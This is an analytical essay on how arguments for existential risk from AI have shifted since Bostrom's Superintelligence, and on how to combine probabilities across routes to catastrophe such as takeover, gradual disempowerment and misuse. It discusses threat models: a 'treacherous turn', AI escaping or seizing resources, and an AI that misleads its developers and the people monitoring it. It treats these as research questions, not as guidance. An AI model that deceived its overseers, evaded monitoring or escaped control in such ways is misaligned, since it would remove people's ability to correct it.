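The best evidence that the arguments have changed is in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019), which Adamczewski wrote while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He began with the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which treats alignment as the main source of danger, assumes that AI will improve in a sudden jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely.

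According to Adamczewski, the sudden jump supports several later steps in the argument. It explains how a single AI could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world, and why developers could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If AI improved gradually, people would probably see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail.

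He found that later arguments had dropped one or more of these features:

| Argument | Is alignment the main problem? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Is existential catastrophe likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Yes | No | They seem to leave open whether the harm would count as existential |
| Misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values | No | No | The harm would rarely be existential in scale |

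Christiano and Grace, two researchers on AI risk, argued that if misaligned AI spreads through the economy, human values will eventually stop shaping the future, even if progress is gradual. Their version depends on how far AI is ahead of people, whereas Bostrom's depends on how far one AI is ahead of the rest. Without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the argument faces a new difficulty, because people might correct misaligned systems while they are still weak. One reader of Adamczewski answered that noticing misalignment doesn't make it easy to fix, and that people might keep using an AI that was "aligned enough" to be useful.

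The table does not fit the complaint that the arguments changed while the conclusion stayed the same, because by 2019 some of the newer arguments supported a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. The practical advice to give priority to AI did stay the same. That advice can still hold after a large change in the estimated danger, since a small chance of losing everything may be reason enough to act. Someone who gave up Bostrom's reasons for expecting extinction but kept saying it was likely would have more to explain. Kulveit and colleagues later argued for the risk of an existential catastrophe without a sudden jump, but they supported it with new premises about work and political influence.

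Adamczewski also found that it was often unclear which argument motivated the people working on AI risk. He thought clarifying this would help people judge the case, choose what to work on and avoid misunderstandings with sympathetic outsiders and sceptics.

Two replies show how easily an outsider could guess wrong about why people worry about AI. One reader was moved mostly by the thought that AI will have a very large impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact good. This reader expected people to cope with gradual misalignment, but mainly because the reader had a general faith in humanity. Another had the impression that many people who cite a sudden jump think it less than 50 per cent likely, but prepare for it because so much is at stake. A critic who proved a jump improbable would be telling these people something they already believed.

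### What the growing number of arguments suggests

When Ngo listed six arguments in 2019, he considered what their number implied. More arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely to be true, but weak arguments are easy to invent, and a single strong one can outweigh them all. He also thought that keeping a conclusion while the reasons for it change is a warning sign of motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. The concern is greater when the people around them consider the belief important.

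Ngo first put this in terms of what "you" conclude and why. An early participant in the debate objected that this was unfair to people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had held several of the supposedly newer concerns all along. Ngo apologised and said he had meant to assess the field as a whole. In the revised text, he writes about the conclusions of a field and calls the growing number of arguments weak evidence against their quality. This is a large change, because a field can change its reasons without any of its members doing so.

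He took the comparison with nuclear weapons as a reason not to read too much into the variety, because early campaigners against the weapons could have had equally mixed motives and still been right to worry.

Besides what they say about the book, Barnett and Erdil reportedly share the suspicion about the variety of arguments. Erdil draws a comparison with economists, who nearly all give the same few reasons for thinking that tariffs are harmful. But economists have a lot of data on tariffs and have had a long time to discard bad arguments. Nobody has data on superintelligence, so one would expect more disagreement whether or not the danger is real.

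The number of arguments depends on how one sorts them. Ngo later added a note to his post saying that he now regards the arguments about maximisers, target loading and prosaic alignment, and part of the one about large impacts, as facets of his "second species" argument. This regrouping made his list much shorter, though nobody had refuted anything on it.

### Four explanations for the shift

In the discussion under his post, Ngo described the changes he had noticed in researchers' views over the previous decade. They worried less about AI improving itself and more about what happens as computing power grows, and more of them expected gradual progress. They had also criticised the argument that a rational AI would have to pursue long-term goals without limit. Ngo was new to the field and thought he might be wrong about some of this.

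One explanation for the new arguments is that the old ones failed. In an online discussion about why people who have studied AI risk tend to believe in it, a sceptic asked why researchers would look for new arguments instead of refining the old ones if those were sound. The sceptic had talked to many researchers who doubted the suggestion in Bostrom's book that a single project would leap ahead of the rest of the world. Another participant replied that writing about a problem Bostrom overlooked doesn't show that he was wrong about the problems he discussed. The sceptic agreed that some newer work refined the old arguments, such as the worry that an AI may acquire internal objectives different from the ones its developers trained it on. But stories in which humanity gradually fades away seemed new to the sceptic.

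The two also disagreed about what Bostrom had argued. The defender did not recall the book relying on a sudden jump, and pointed out that instrumental convergence doesn't require one project to win. The sceptic answered that Bostrom had combined instrumental convergence with a single winner to show that people must solve everything in advance. Adamczewski reads Bostrom similarly on this point. If the sceptic and Adamczewski are right, giving up the jump doesn't affect instrumental convergence, but it removes an important reason for thinking that alignment has to work the first time. Anyone who still thinks so needs another reason, or should be less worried than before.

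A second explanation is that new people brought new arguments. A commenter on the summary of Adamczewski's history suggested that the AI risk community had come to include people it once left out. Some people in 2010 surely thought that the main danger was bad people using AI, but nobody counted them as part of the community then. Its arguments changed when it included them, even though nobody had changed their mind.

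The sceptic in the online discussion thought newcomers were also evidence against the old arguments, because they would have repeated those arguments if they had found them convincing. Ngo does mention some people who entered the field because of the original arguments and later disagreed with them. Their verdict deserves some weight, because they were sympathetic and had looked closely. But researchers have little reason to publish an argument that someone has already made well, so new writing will contain mostly new arguments even if everyone accepts the old ones.

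Progress in AI may also have changed the arguments. One commenter on Ngo's post thought that successes with narrow AI had made it more plausible that people could build the parts of a superintelligence themselves. If taking over the world requires five such parts instead of 500, people can build them all, and the argument need not assume that an AI builds most of them by improving itself. On this account, researchers stopped stressing self-improvement because the case no longer depended on it. That is a good reason to change an argument, provided that people who become more worried when AI turns out more capable than expected also become less worried when it turns out easier to control than expected.

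Finally, perhaps only the emphasis changed. The early participant who objected to Ngo's wording remembered that people had worried years before about whether humans could be trusted with great power and what would happen if many AI systems competed, but had written less clearly about these worries. Another commenter noted that early writers also asked whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values, a problem that has nothing to do with a sudden jump.

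A similar recollection appears in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a thread in which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, took questions about an interview. A commenter told him that people on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, had noticed many important problems with the classic arguments. The commenter was pessimistic about AI but had never thought those arguments captured most of the reasons for pessimism. By this account, the commenter did not switch arguments, but the recollection is awkward for the community. If well-informed pessimists had other reasons all along, outsiders who carefully answered the classic arguments were addressing arguments that mattered less to those pessimists than they appeared to.

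Ngo said he would be surprised if any one of new people, changed minds or a change of emphasis was mainly responsible for all the shifts. The evidence supports him, but it consists largely of participants' memories, and people tend to remember having been right. He counted new people and changed minds as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The early participant replied that even important fields have some of both, so only an unusual amount should count. Ngo answered that he had found more shifts than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". The early participant agreed that this was a reasonable way to update.

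### A person who switches and a group that disagrees

Suppose three residents oppose a new road. One minds the noise, one minds the cost, and one doesn't want to lose the wood it would cut through. When the council shows that the road will be quiet, the first should object less, but the third can go on objecting without evading anything, because her reason had nothing to do with noise. It would look more like evasion if a single resident complained only about noise, learned that the road would be quiet, and immediately objected just as passionately about the wood, though he might have cared about the wood all along.

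A charge of evasion therefore has to be about one person, or an organisation that takes positions as one. The critic has to show that this person gave an argument as a main reason, could no longer defend it, replaced it with another, and stayed just as confident without learning anything that would justify doing so. If Bostrom expects a sudden jump and Christiano doesn't, they disagree, but each may have held the same view for years.

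A group can be hard to criticize even when none of its members is evading objections. If every member replies to an objection that it applies only to somebody else's argument, the critic will never finish, even though every reply may be true. This is the complaint that the case has no fixed target, and a text the group agreed on might answer it.

Yudkowsky is the obvious person to examine because he has written about the subject for more than twenty years, but his critics make incompatible charges against him. In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one critic said that Yudkowsky's core views dated from around 2005 and had not changed in response to the success of deep learning. The critic also reported that other reviewers had found the book too similar to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. If the critic is right, Yudkowsky may have ignored important evidence, but he hasn't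 switched arguments to avoid it.

Yudkowsky replied in that discussion to remarks about his pay, though not to the charge of untestability. He wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, he realised that alignment might be a problem and told the organisation's main donor, who had been paying for a rush to build more capable AI. In the early 2020s, he announced that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the world instead. The first change shows that he once gave up a convenient conclusion. He became more pessimistic with the second, so it doesn't show whether encouraging evidence would make him less so.

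The sudden jump is a better test. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a runaway explosion in an AI's abilities) includes a complaint that the first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes straight from current models to strong superintelligence, skipping the period when people might use moderately capable AI to help align the next generation. According to the same passage, Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that it doesn't matter whether there is a jump. If he used to say that the danger depended on a jump, he would have changed his argument and would owe his readers an explanation. But he may always have expected a jump without thinking that his conclusion depended on it. To tell which is true, one would have to find what he wrote about this before people began to doubt the jump.

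Dated statements of this kind could also help to distinguish the explanations for the wider shift:

| Explanation | What dated statements would show |
|---|---|
| The old arguments failed | People stop using an argument after somebody answers it, and become less worried |
| New people brought new arguments | Earlier members keep their old arguments, and newcomers write the new ones |
| AI itself changed | Arguments change after surprising results, and good news makes people less worried |
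| Only the emphasis moved | The newer arguments already appear in older texts by the same people |
| Evasion | The same person replaces a failed argument with a new one and stays just as worried |

Barnett used this kind of record to defend himself when a reader of the essay by him and his colleagues found it hard to trust people whose company exists to speed up AI. He replied that he had expressed his doubts about AI risk in hundreds of comments, posts and conversations since at least 2023, and had not planned to start a company until very shortly before he did. Another forum user looked up one of his older comments and thought his forecast had stayed much the same, but that he had come to view it more favourably. Even a good record may leave room for argument, but both sides can check it.

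Most people who worry about AI have left no such record. They could start one by writing down which argument persuades them most and how worried they would still be if that argument turned out to be wrong.

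## How several routes change the probability

Someone who believes in three routes to catastrophe should usually be more worried than someone who believes in only one of them. How much more depends on how likely each route is and on whether the routes tend to happen together.

### The limits on the total

The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot be smaller than the chance of the likeliest one. It also cannot be larger than the sum of their chances, or than 100 per cent:

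largest single chance ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of all the chances (at most 1).

Suppose somebody gives takeover a 10 per cent chance, gradual disempowerment 5 per cent and misuse 5 per cent. The probability that at least one of them happens is then between 10 and 20 per cent. It is 10 per cent if gradual disempowerment and misuse happen only when a takeover does too, and 20 per cent if no two of the routes happen together.

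The figure for gradual disempowerment could mean the chance that it is what ends human control. Since humanity can lose its future only once, the routes would then exclude one another, and the total would be 20 per cent. The figure could also mean the chance that gradual disempowerment would lead to catastrophe if nothing else did so first. The rest of the example uses this second meaning, under which the routes can overlap and adding their probabilities counts some futures twice.

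If the routes are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others, the easiest method is to work out the chance of escaping all of them and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05)

= 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95

= 1 − 0.812

= 0.188, or 18.8 per cent.

If the routes are independent, the total probability is only 1.2 percentage points below the sum of their separate probabilities, because independent unlikely events rarely coincide. Someone who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate the total by at most 1.2 points, but can overestimate it by nearly nine.

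Small chances also accumulate slowly. It would take 22 independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each to make catastrophe 90 per cent likely. To justify being nearly certain of catastrophe, someone needs either a very large number of routes or at least one that is likely by itself.

### When the routes share a premise

Now suppose that all three routes require the same premise, such as that AI will keep improving for decades, and that this premise has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The routes keep their overall chances of 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Since none of them can happen if the premise is false, each must be twice as likely if it is true: 20, 10 and 10 per cent. If the routes are otherwise independent, the calculation is

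P(at least one, if the premise is true) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.352

P(at least one) = 0.50 × 0.352 = 0.176, or 17.6 per cent.

If the premise has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, the routes must be five times as likely when it holds, which makes them 50, 25 and 25 per cent:

P(at least one, if the premise is true) = 1 − 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.719

P(at least one) = 0.20 × 0.719 = 0.144, or 14.4 per cent.

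The total falls only from 18.8 to 14.4 per cent, even when the shared premise is quite doubtful. The effect that a single discovery could have on the total changes much more.

| How the routes are related | Total now | If the premise proves false | If the premise proves true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.8% | No shared premise | No shared premise |
| All three need a premise that is 50% likely | 17.6% | 0% | 35.2% |
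| All three need a premise that is 20% likely | 14.4% | 0% | 71.9% |
| Only takeover and gradual disempowerment need a premise that is 50% likely | 18.3% | 5% | 31.6% |

If the three routes share a premise, a critic who refutes it removes all of them. If the routes are independent, a critic who refutes takeover, the most likely one, still faces a 9.8 per cent chance of catastrophe from the other two. But a shared premise can also weaken the critic's position. In the third row, someone who was fairly relaxed about a 14.4 per cent chance should become very worried on learning that the premise is true.

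The bottom row is closest to the pattern found earlier, in which takeover and gradual disempowerment both require AI that outperforms people at a wide range of work, while misuse of weapons does not. Refuting the premise that AI will reach that level would remove most of the danger in this example but leave the 5 per cent from misuse.

### One project and many projects

Routes are not the only thing that can multiply. A takeover could also come from any of a large number of AI systems, and a writer on LessWrong used this to argue that the risk is both conjunctive and disjunctive. For any one AGI project to cause doom directly, the writer thought, four things have to happen. The percentages are the writer's guesses for the first such project, and each assumes that the conditions above it have come true:

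- The AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned (35 per cent).
- Its developers fail to align it (25 per cent).
- It gets access to resources in the real world, or escapes (75 per cent).
- It is powerful enough to take over, alone or together with other AI systems (80 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 5.25 per cent. The writer also tried much more pessimistic figures of 65, 85, 85 and 95 per cent. Those give a little under 45 per cent, so humanity would still be more likely than not to survive the first project.

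But people will probably build many AGIs, and to avoid doom at least one of the four conditions has to fail for each of them. The writer put the total risk from all projects at about 25 per cent. If each project carried an independent risk of 5.25 per cent, six projects would push the total past 25 per cent and twenty would bring it to 66 per cent. The writer expected far more than twenty AGIs, but also expected their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk from each to fall, because developers would get better at alignment with practice and aligned AGIs could help with alignment and monitoring. The 25 per cent is the writer's judgement of how far these effects offset one another, not a calculation.

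If the judgement is roughly right, most of the danger comes after the first AGI. The writer concluded that alignment methods have to keep working on more powerful systems, and that limiting how many groups can build AGI is crucial, especially since later builders may be less careful than specialised laboratories. This differs from the view that everything depends on a single first attempt.

The writer nevertheless doubted the value of arguing over whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive, because any event can be described either way. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, a conjunction is never likelier than any of its parts and a disjunction is never less likely, but one can't judge how likely either is without estimating the probabilities of the parts. An event that requires ten independent things to go right, each with a 99 per cent chance, is still about 90 per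 cent likely. A catastrophe that could come about in ten ways, each with a chance of one in a thousand, is at most 1 per cent likely. The writer thought some of Soares's conditions for survival were very likely to be met, like the ten things in the first example. One of them, having people work on alignment as part of AGI development, seemed to have basically happened already.

### Four layers of safety

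Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the probability from the other side and ask how humanity might survive. Their argument for the danger has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Survival requires one of the premises to be false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
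- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

"AI Survival Stories" compares the ways humanity might survive AI to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if it gets through every slice. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first slice, technical plateau, fails, times the chance that the second, cultural plateau, fails given that the first did, and so on.

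To see what this implies, Cappelen and colleagues imagine people with different opinions. Each layer's figure is the chance that it works if the earlier layers have failed.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
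| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements that look reasonable for one layer become enormous when compounded over four. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this figure to the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. For a hesitant pessimist, who thinks each layer has between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of working, the paper puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower end should be about 32 per cent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

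Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Somebody who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance still leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction below 5 per cent, they must also be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will then work. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each layer make such strong optimism unreasonable. For example, a ban would need rivals to cooperate for a very long time, and overseeing increasingly powerful AI would need increasingly reliable tools.

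The layers don't have to be independent, but the estimates must be careful: the one for oversight has to be conditional on alignment having already failed. An AI that misled its developers about its goals during training might also mislead the people monitoring it, so monitoring deserves less trust in that case than it normally would.

One layer can even weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, as they might have after an accident, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. So improving one layer may lower the total risk by less than the multiplication suggests. It doesn't follow that people should let accidents happen, and Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

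They deliberately leave open how the destruction would happen, whether by a virus, military weapons or gradual economic disempowerment. This keeps the calculation simple, but the layers don't protect equally against every route. Oversight is meant to detect systems that want to destroy humanity, and in gradual disempowerment there may be no such system. An AI that faithfully obeys its owner could also help that owner kill people. To cover every route, alignment therefore has to mean more than getting AI to do what its owners want, and its chance of success is probably lower than it would be if takeover were the only threat.

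The time span also affects the probability. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, whereas Dung's deadline is 2100 and Carlsmith's was 2070. A technical plateau that lasts until 2070 is much easier to believe in than one that lasts for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues also don't count a future in which AI rules humanity but leaves people considerable freedom in their own lives. That future would be an existential catastrophe as defined here if people could never regain control.

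### A minimum and a maximum

Dung also breaks the problem into parts, but multiplying the chances of his five premises gives only a minimum for the chance that humanity loses its future. Suppose a reader gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each later one an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In the other 67 per cent of cases at least one premise is false, but humanity might still lose its future in some way the argument doesn't describe. If that happened in a tenth of those cases, it would add nearly 7 points, for a total of about 39 per cent.

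A reader who multiplies the five figures and treats the result as the total risk from AI assumes that this tenth is zero. A critic can make a similar mistake after cutting one premise from 80 to 8 per cent. The product falls from 33 to about 3 per cent, but the total risk may fall much less, because catastrophe may still happen by another route when the premise is false.

*AI Survival Stories* multiplies the four layers' chances of failure, and the result is closer to a maximum for the risk. If each layer really would save humanity by itself, destruction requires all four to fail, but something else might save humanity even then. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a category for other survival stories. If the moderate optimist added one and gave it a 50 per cent chance, the risk would drop from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent they call significant,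 so whether the moderate optimist faces a significant risk can depend on whether this category is included. They see no obvious reason why the addition would vindicate the strong optimist, and it would not, since 3.1 per cent is still more than 300 times the strong optimist's figure.

Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes Dung's product too low as an estimate of the total probability, while leaving out a way of surviving makes Cappelen and colleagues' product too high.

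### What uncertainty about the figures does

Hardly anyone is sure of figures like these. A forum commenter argued that this uncertainty lowers both the mean and the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe when catastrophe requires several conditions, and raises both when survival does. The commenter cited Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions.

A small example shows that the claim fails for means. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance. The catastrophe then has a 25 per cent chance. Now suppose instead that you don't know whether the chance of each step is 10 or 90 per cent, and think both equally likely. If your uncertainty about one step has nothing to do with your uncertainty about the other, there are four equally likely results:

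0.1 × 0.1 = 1%; 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%; 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%; 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Suppose two independent steps could lead to a catastrophe. Instead of a known probability of 50 per cent, each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the other. If a catastrophe requires both steps, the four possible results are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their mean is still 25 per cent, but the median drops from 25 to 9 per cent. If either step is enough, the results are 19, 91, 91 and 99 per cent. The mean is still 75 per cent, but the median rises from 75 to 91 per cent.

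The means stay the same because the average of a product of two unrelated quantities is the product of their averages. If the two figures tend to be high or low together, the means do change, but in the opposite direction from the one the commenter expected. Suppose the chances of both steps are 10 per cent or both are 90 per cent, perhaps because both depend on how competent governments are. When both steps are necessary, the result is 1 or 81 per cent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 per cent. When either is enough, it is 19 or 99 per cent, and the mean falls from 75 to 59 per cent. In general, for two steps with chances p and q,

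mean of (p × q) = mean of p × mean of q + covariance of p and q,

where the covariance is positive if p and q tend to be high or low together. In the disjunctive case the same covariance is subtracted.

The claim about medians is often right, but not always. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, and for each there is a five-in-six chance that its probability is 60 per cent and a one-in-six chance that it is zero. The average for each step is 50 per cent. But there is about a 69 per cent chance that both probabilities are 60 per cent, so the median result is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, which is higher than the 25 per cent given by multiplying the averages.

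The mean is the right figure to use when betting on whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose you toss a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 1 per cent of the time, and then toss the chosen coin. Before the first toss, you should give heads on the second toss a 50 per cent chance, even though you know the second coin will be heavily biased.

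The choice of average made a large difference in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry to an essay contest on AI risk. Bates gave about 1.6 per cent as the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and argued that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Bates started with a survey in which 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probabilities of six steps modelled on Carlsmith's. Bates created 5,000 artificial forecasts by taking one answer for each step, possibly from a different person each time, and multiplying the six figures. About half of the forecasts were below 3 per cent, and about a twentieth were 50 per cent or more.

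The 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, an average that a few extremely low forecasts can pull down sharply. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is about 9.6 per cent. If each person's six answers stay together, the ordinary mean is about 17.3 per cent. Mixing different people's answers therefore lowers the mean from 17.3 to 9.6 per cent, and switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers it to 1.6. Bates acknowledged that neither change depends on new information about AI.

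Mixing the answers treats people's opinions about the steps as independent, and one reader objected to this with an example. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the six steps a 10 per cent chance and another gives each 99 per cent. Their totals are one in a million and about 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6 per cent. Mixing would make sense if each forecaster might be right about some steps and wrong about others, but they probably differ because one is more pessimistic about AI in general, in which case it is more sensible to ask which of them is right. Bates answered that most of the correlation in the survey involved the question of how hard alignment is, but accepted that mixing might have roughly halved the result.

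Bates's spread of forecasts is more useful than the headline figure. It suggests that people who want to reduce their uncertainty should investigate whether humanity could contain an AI that tried to take over, since answers to that question did most to separate the low forecasts from the high ones. Both figures also depend on the six-step model. Bates notes that the model allows for only one AGI, which leaves out what worried the LessWrong writer.

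Uncertainty about the model can matter more than uncertainty about the figures in it. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in a model that puts the risk at 2 per cent, and give the remaining 10 per cent to one that puts it at 90 per cent. Your overall estimate should be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 90, or 10.8 per cent, and 9 points of that come from the model you think is probably wrong. A pessimist who is nearly sure of catastrophe should likewise lower their estimate a little to allow for the chance that their model is wrong.

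### How a list affects the people who read it

The figures in all these calculations come from people's judgement, and psychologists have found that it depends on how somebody describes the possibilities.

Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a tree for a car that fails to start. In their summary, they report that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Adding detail to the tree made little difference, but people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

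Suppose somebody blames the battery for 40 per cent of failures and puts 5 per cent under "all other problems". If the tree has no branch for the battery, "all other problems" should rise to 45 per cent. In practice people move only part of the missing share there, which is called insensitivity to a missing branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They concluded that it happens mainly because people give too little weight to causes they don't think of. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to could make it worse.

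In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation of such results. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In a typical experiment, one group estimates the probability that someone died of natural causes, and another estimates the probability that the person died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the theory predicts a higher estimate for the second. It also predicts that listing specific alternatives, such as accidents and murder, will lower the estimate for natural causes.

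Rottenstreich and Tversky later found the same effect with a short account of a criminal trial. Some people judged the chance that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Others judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and their median estimate was higher.

The effect does not always appear. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared short and spelled-out descriptions of the same events, varying how typical the named example was, and their results went against the theory's prediction. They were testing the idea that people who hear the name of a category think mainly of typical members. If so, naming an example people already had in mind may add little.

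None of these experiments tested questions about AI. If their findings carry over, somebody asked about "a takeover, gradual disempowerment, misuse or some other catastrophe caused by AI" would probably give a higher figure than somebody asked about "a catastrophe caused by AI", though both questions cover the same events. Splitting takeover into a sudden and a slow version could raise the figure further. Sotala's table of alternatives could therefore make readers more worried even if it taught them nothing new. A list of ways to survive, like the one in *AI Survival Stories*, should have the opposite effect.

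But a reader who sees only a takeover argument may forget the other routes, as people in the experiments forgot the missing branches. The experiments show that the two ways of asking give inconsistent answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth. The longer list may lead readers to overestimate the danger, or it may correct an estimate that was too low because they had thought of only one route.

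These results also concern alternatives, any one of which is enough for the event to happen. They don't directly test the effect of dividing an event into many steps that must all occur, so they only weakly support Soares's complaint that doing this makes the event look too improbable.

Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many out of 100 futures like ours a given route would lead to catastrophe. It also helps to estimate the total before looking at any list of routes, then estimate each route and compare. An estimate of 10 per cent for takeover contradicts a total of 5 per cent. If someone gives the three routes 10, 5 and 5 per cent but puts the total at 30, they must think there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe by an unlisted route, and should try to say what it might be.

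## What would count against a case with several routes

The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by takeover, gradual disempowerment or misuse is false only if none of the three causes one. A critic who proves that AI will never seize control of the world still has to rule out the other two routes, because someone can accept the proof and still expect a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment or misuse.

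Refuting every route is a lot of work, but a critic can finish it if the list is closed, meaning that the proponent expects the catastrophe to come only by one of the named routes. An open list ends with something like "or some way not yet thought of". Nobody can examine that last item because nobody has said what it is, so refuting everything else on the list doesn't refute the whole case.

Leaving the list of routes open is often reasonable. A list made in 1900 of ways to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb, and the experiments with fault trees suggest that people give too little weight to causes they don't see listed. Optimists also leave their lists open when they trust that engineers, governments or somebody else will find a way to keep AI safe, and a pessimist can't examine the unnamed safeguards either.

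Evidence for the named routes to catastrophe isn't evidence for an unnamed one, so a proponent who says there may be other routes should say how much of the total probability they assign to those, and why. If they assign most of it there, the arguments about takeover, gradual disempowerment and misuse explain little of their worry, and answering those arguments won't change it much.

### Why a safer claim is harder to refute

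The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a single working machine would refute it. A bare claim that something exists can't be refuted this way. One white raven would prove that there are white ravens, but a thousand black ones don't contradict the claim, because nobody can search every place at every time.

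The claim that AI will one day cause an existential catastrophe by some route is like the claim about white ravens, because every year without a catastrophe is compatible with it. Adding a deadline, as Dung does with 2100, makes it possible for the claim to turn out false. But critics couldn't be certain it was false until the deadline had passed, and people want to know how worried to be now.

Popper thought claims of existence could still be useful to science, because they can become testable as part of a larger theory that describes what to look for. His example was hafnium, element 72. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. A threat argument can help in the same way if it predicts what AI systems, firms or governments will do before the catastrophe, which an appeal to "some way not yet thought of" does not do.

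Popper also stressed that the more information a statement contains, the less probable it is. Rain on Saturday is less probable than rain at some point in the weekend, and a dry Saturday refutes a forecast of rain for Saturday but not one for the weekend. He concluded that scientists should not aim for high probability, since the easiest way to get it is to say very little.

In the invented example with chances of 10, 5 and 5 per cent, someone who claims only that there will be a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Adding gradual disempowerment raises the chance to 14.5 per cent, and adding misuse raises it to 18.8. Each addition makes the claim true in more possible futures, so fewer futures would prove it false. Proponents who call such a case robust and critics who call it hard to refute are both describing this property.

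So the proponent shouldn't present robustness as extra evidence, and the critic shouldn't take the claim's being hard to refute as a sign that it is false. In an online discussion of this mistake, one participant argued that if a claim is unfalsifiable, its denial must be too, so unfalsifiability can't count against both. That isn't true in Popper's sense, since "some ravens are white" is unfalsifiable but finding a white raven would refute its denial. But the participant was right that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Another participant suggested being suspicious of practically untestable claims that people hold with high confidence. By that standard, an estimate of 18.8 per cent with an open list is much less suspicious than one of 95 per cent.

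### How the estimate can fall

A critic can weaken a case without proving it false. The quickest way is to refute a premise that several routes share. For example, takeover and gradual disempowerment both seem to require AI that outdoes people at a wide range of work.

A critic can also lower the routes one by one, or argue that a route ends in something short of existential catastrophe. In the example, which treats the routes as independent, these criticisms have the following effects:

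| What the critic shows | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 5% | 5% | 18.8% |
| There will be no takeover | 0% | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Every route is half as likely as people thought | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| People would recover their influence in half the cases of gradual disempowerment | 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 16.6% |
| There will be no takeover, but misuse is twice as likely | 0% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

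Removing takeover leaves a total of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. That is a little over half the original total, even though takeover was as likely as the other two routes put together. Three objections that each halve the chance of one route would lower the total about as much as a complete refutation of takeover.

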